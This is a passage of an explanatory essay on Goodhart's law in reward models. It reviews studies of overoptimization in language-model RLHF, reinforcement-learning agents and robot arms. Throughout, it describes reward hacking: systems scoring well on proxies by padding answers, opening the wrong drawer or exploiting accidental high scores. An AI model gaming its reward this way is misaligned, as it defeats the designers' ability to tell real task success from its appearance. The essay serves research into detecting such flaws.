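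The outcome is much worse in their second example. The goal averages 1 and cannot fall below 0, and the errors follow a power law but tend to be largest where the goal is lowest. Among states above a high threshold m, the average goal is about (η/m)^(k−1), where η is the smallest possible error and a larger k means a lighter tail. With η = 1 and m = 10, it is about 0.01 for k = 3 and 0.001 for k = 4. Selection drives the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when the tail is lighter. This is the reverse of the independent case, because with a lighter tail a state has to be worse before it produces an error of a given size.

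Majka and El-Mhamdi built this example to make a point, and nobody knows how often real errors behave this way. But if η is small and the tail is not too heavy, the errors in ordinary states are tiny and the proxy looks excellent there.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a dependence that seems more likely in practice. A program recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen, and the proxy underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 candidate programs, the proxy correlates with the true score at 0.8. The program with the best proxy value, 61,099, has a true score of 986, while the best true score is 56,539. The proxy underestimates the drift from the start, but a test on past data cannot reveal this because the users in the data don't react to the new program.

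### A true score that rises and then falls

The standard experiment is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers from a language model, and they trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 percent of the labels. They then optimized the language model's answers against each smaller model and tracked the gold score.

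They did this in two ways. In *best-of-n* selection, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes. In both cases the gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the small model's score kept climbing. For best-of-n the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, another measure of how far the new behaviour is from the old, and α and β are constants for each reward model. The score starts at zero, peaks at d = α/2β, and is back at zero when d is twice that. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then confirmed it with n up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their peak came later and was higher.

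A noisy proxy with thin-tailed errors can't produce such a curve, because the goal would keep rising. Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that either the noise has some other distribution or another kind of Goodhart effect is involved. They think most of the fall comes from the second, specifically extremal Goodhart, because optimization produces answers outside the range the reward model was trained on. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

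Best-of-n is the more interesting case because it only returns answers that the original language model wrote. The top-scoring answer out of 60,000 is very unusual, but it was always a possible output, and each reward model would have given it the same score before the experiment as during it. So the flaw was already present in the original range of answers, and selection made it matter. Ordinary tests gave only a partial warning. Gao and colleagues expected reward models with the same error on the held-out labels to be equally robust to optimization, and found weak evidence that they were. Reinforcement learning can reach answers that the original model would practically never write, and a sample of its ordinary answers is even weaker evidence about those.

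### The same reward with another learner

A test can also fail because the next system to use the proxy behaves differently from the last one. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) examines a common method in which an agent and a reward model are trained together. A judge compares clips of the agent's behaviour, the reward model learns from the comparisons, and the agent trains on the reward model. Researchers usually report how well that agent does. McKinney and colleagues instead froze the finished reward model and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

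McKinney and colleagues ran their main test on a simulated running robot, and a program with access to the true reward made the comparisons. They varied how long the first agent trained, up to 8 million steps, but kept the number of comparisons the same. For each training length, they produced ten reward models and trained five new agents on each. More training made the first agents better and the new agents worse. After the longest training, nearly all the clips showed good running, so the reward models had few examples of the bad running that every new agent starts with. They hypothesize that this is why the new agents did worse. In their small grid worlds, longer training did not clearly have the same effect.

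One of those grid worlds has two rooms, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The first agents stayed there, so the reward models had little data about the outer room. Single reward models gave some squares in the outer room very high scores by accident, and many new agents headed for those squares and earned almost nothing. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward models, the accidental scores shrank and every new agent did at least as well as the first ones. Averaging made almost no difference to the first agents, so testing only those agents would not have revealed its benefit.

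The frozen reward model was the same function for both agents, and its flaw was present before the second agent started training. A check on the first agent's behaviour would have missed the flaw, but a check on a beginner's behaviour would probably have found it, because an agent could reach the relevant states without being a powerful optimizer. The proxy was bad for new agents from the start of their training. This looks like construct error if the designers claim that the reward model describes the task, but not if they claim only that it can guide the agent it was trained alongside.

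Hand-written rewards have a similar problem. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues used a game in which an agent on a small grid has to eat as often as possible, but can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The true score is the number of steps without hunger. They wrote 5,196 reward functions by giving different values to the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not, and trained ten agents on each. Then they changed one setting of the learning method and ranked the reward functions again by the true score.

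The rankings hardly agreed, scoring between 0.04 and 0.12 on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Agreement between pairs of different learning algorithms, tested on 107 reward functions, ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. Testing ten agents per function leaves a lot of noise, which lowers these scores, but some differences remained after 1,000 repetitions. One reward function produced about 94,000 steps without hunger when the learner discounted future rewards heavily, and about 13,000 when it discounted them lightly.

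Neither explanation of failure fits this result well. The reward function and the true score were the same in every state, and even a complete comparison of the two would not show which states a learner will reach, because that depends on the learner.

The second half of the study is a clearer case. Thirty people with experience in reinforcement learning wrote reward functions that were supposed to work wherever the food and water were. 83 percent of the rewards led an ideal learner to the intended behaviour when the food and water were close together, but only 47 percent did when they were at opposite corners. One participant gave 0.5 points for being hungry but not thirsty, so when the food was far away, the best strategy was to stay by the water and starve. This is construct error, because the reward was supposed to work in every layout. Booth and colleagues detected it by calculating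 the best strategy for each reward, which is possible on a small grid.

### Whose outputs to test

Public tests of reward models mostly measure *accuracy*, the share of answer pairs that a reward model ranks correctly, usually on answers from a mixture of other language models. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models on different mixtures of answers from the language model they were about to train and answers from a public dataset. A large reward model again supplied the true scores.

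| Training pairs from the model's own answers | Accuracy on its own answers | Accuracy on the public dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |

The reward model with the best public score was the worst at judging the answers it would be used on during training. Razin and colleagues report that training with reward models like this works poorly and tends to cause reward hacking. Testing the reward model on those answers before training would reveal this flaw. A developer who relied on the public score might say afterwards that training broke the reward model, although it was already weak on the kind of answers training started from.

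Accuracy is also the wrong criterion for some purposes. Razin and colleagues altered the true reward so that it ranked all answers correctly but gave them nearly equal scores. Training on this altered reward was slow because the language model got almost no signal about which answers to prefer, and less accurate reward models did better in the same time. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows as the variance of the scores shrinks. Across the five reward models and this altered one, the improvement in the true score after one pass through the training data correlated at 0.83 with the variance and at −0.51 with public accuracy. The negative correlation shouldn't be read as a general law, because it comes from six cases, one of them built to be accurate and slow. The same reward model can give varied scores to one language model's answers and similar scores to another's,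 so different language models need different reward models.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that a public test can predict a reward model's performance much better in some uses than in others. Their test has 1,865 prompts, most of which ask the reward model to pick the one good answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, test scores correlated at 0.87 with performance in picking the best of 16 answers on other tasks.

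They also used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. Reward models with very low test scores gave poor results, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 worked about equally well, raising the language model's average score on its tasks from 54 to about 60. Some reward models with top scores hardly helped. These reward models had started from a different base model than the language model being trained, or had been trained on different kinds of prompts.

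Picking the best of 16 is mild selection among answers the language model already writes, so a check on ordinary answers suits it. Reinforcement learning optimizes harder, and the mismatched reward models seem to be proxies that worked until they were optimized against. Malik and colleagues don't show whether those reward models were already less accurate on the starting model's own answers. If they were, a test on those answers would have caught the problem. Developers can at least check before training whether the reward model and the language model have different ancestry, even though the score doesn't show it.

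### Checking again after each round

Another way to test the right outputs is to wait until the optimizer has produced them. In *iterated* training, people collect new judgements on the latest outputs, retrain the reward model and optimize again. Gao and colleagues predicted from their formula for reinforcement learning that dividing the same total distance d into k rounds would add βd × log k to the final score. Using two rounds instead of one would add 0.69βd, a third round would add another 0.41βd, and a fourth another 0.29βd.

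Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on a small language model. In each round, a larger reward model stood in for the humans and judged responses to 1,000 prompts. The gap between proxy and true score tended to shrink from round to round. For most methods the gains became small after the third round, which roughly matches the formula, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth round whichever method they used.

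Training on all the judgements collected so far worked far better than training on only the latest ones or on a sample from each round. This is consistent with the trouble McKinney and colleagues had with reward models trained on too little bad behaviour. Starting each round from the original language model was safe, while continuing from the latest one often carried early damage forward.

So people could detect these flaws, but only by first making the optimizer produce the bad outputs. This supports the claim that a wider check would have found the divergence, but such a check always comes one round after the optimization it examines. Each round also trains a new reward model, which is a new proxy with its own unexamined errors.

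### One flaw at two strengths

The clearest evidence that an ordinary check can predict a failure comes from robotics. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle of several drawers, using a reward model called Robometer that scores camera images. Sometimes the robot opened the upper drawer instead, a "wrong-object failure". Training with Robometer raised successes from 17 to 27 percent and wrong-object failures from 14 to 25 percent. Training the same robot on the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete raised successes by 14 points and wrong-object failures by about 2. The difference between the two rewards also appeared on a physical robot.

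Two common checks missed the problem. The success rate was going up, and Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85 percent of the time. But most failures were attempts that made no progress, which are easy to score low. Robometer scored a success above a wrong-object failure only 54 percent of the time.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for ideal optimization under a KL penalty. Optimization multiplies each attempt's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the attempt's score and β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. When optimization is weak, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score is above the average for the attempts it can replace. In the drawer task, successes averaged 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32, so both outcomes became more common, and attempts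 that made no progress became less common.

Strong optimization mostly produces the outcome with the highest scores. In a second drawer study, which used a different starting policy, wrong-object failures scored 0.70 on average and successes scored 0.63. The table applies the formula to that study's starting rates, simplified by giving every attempt the average score for its outcome.

| Strength of optimization (1/β) | Successes | Wrong-object failures | Other failures |
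|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 17% | 60% |
| 3 | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| 6 | 45% | 49% | 6% |
| 10 | 40% | 59% | 1% |
| 30 | 15% | 85% | 0% |

The reward model makes the same mistake in every row, but someone who stopped at 6 would report that training had nearly doubled the success rate, while someone who went on to 30 would report a textbook case of Goodhart's law. Luo and colleagues therefore treat the growth of an existing error and the classical decline as two regimes of one continuum. Their full training runs stayed in the first regime. In a more restricted set-up, where the robot could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise, two runs reached the second, and success fell as the formula predicted.

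The formula needs only the starting policy's attempts, so Luo and colleagues turned it into a test. They ran the untrained policy 120 to 512 times, sorted the attempts by outcome, and compared the average scores. A single training run takes far more attempts, 5,040. The test's prediction was right in all nine studies, and in seven they made it before training. In a cube-stacking task, the test flagged one of three arrangements. Training raised wrong-object stacks from 20 to 69 percent in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two.

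In these cases the flaw was already detectable in ordinary behaviour, which is about the best evidence available that optimization did not break the proxy. But the test works only if somebody thinks of wrong-object failures and counts them separately, because they don't show up in the overall accuracy figure. The formula also only makes existing behaviour more or less common, while full training, as Luo and colleagues note, creates new behaviour too. If a failure never occurs in the first 512 attempts, it has no average score to compare.

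### Reading the shape of the curve

People often treat a true score that rises and then falls as the mark of a proxy that worked until someone over-optimized it, and a score that falls from the start as the mark of a proxy that was never any good. For ideal optimization under a KL penalty, it's possible to say exactly what the shape means. Putting the goal in place of an outcome in Luo and colleagues' calculation gives

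rate of change of average G, as 1/β increases = covariance of G and M

where the covariance is the one under the policy at that moment. The true score therefore rises at first if M and G are positively correlated under the starting policy, and falls at first if they are negatively correlated. The peak is the point where the correlation has dropped to zero.

So an initial fall is good evidence of construct error if the claim was that the proxy correlates with the goal in ordinary behaviour. An initial rise rules out that error, but not a serious flaw in part of the ordinary range, since the robots' success rate rose while they learned to open the wrong drawer.

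Whether the outcome rises before it falls depends more on where people start than on the kind of proxy they have. Two districts paid for homework. Learning would rise and then fall in the district that started between zero and four hours, but would fall from the beginning in the one that started between six and ten.

A later fall in the true score doesn't show what caused it either. It could come from rare large errors under best-of-n selection, from a relation between proxy and goal that changes beyond some threshold, or from a proxy that leaves out something valuable. The size of the fall is slightly more informative. If selection among the original outputs takes the true score below its starting value, the errors can't be independent of the goal, because independent errors can at most cancel the gains.

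Real training also doesn't follow the formula exactly. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a language model on yes-or-no legal questions with a proxy that scored answers by counting citations, legal jargon and words, regardless of whether the answers were right. Accuracy fell from 50 to 44 to 33 percent over the first three checkpoints, all within the first tenth of training, without rising first. By the end it was 7 percent on a larger set of questions.

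This looks like the curve of a proxy that never measured the goal, and some independent evidence supports that reading. Before training, a related score for lawyerly style was already slightly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. But most of the collapse came from responses that lacked a properly formatted answer. The share that contained one fell from 90 to 11 percent. The yes or no was supposed to come at the end, the proxy rewarded length, and the responses grew until they hit a limit of 256 tokens (roughly, pieces of words). An early fall can therefore also occur when a system leaves its ordinary range almost immediately, before the first checkpoint. Sahoo and Shenk ran the training only once, and say that testing the trained model with a higher limit would show whether it had learned to avoid answering or had just run out of room.
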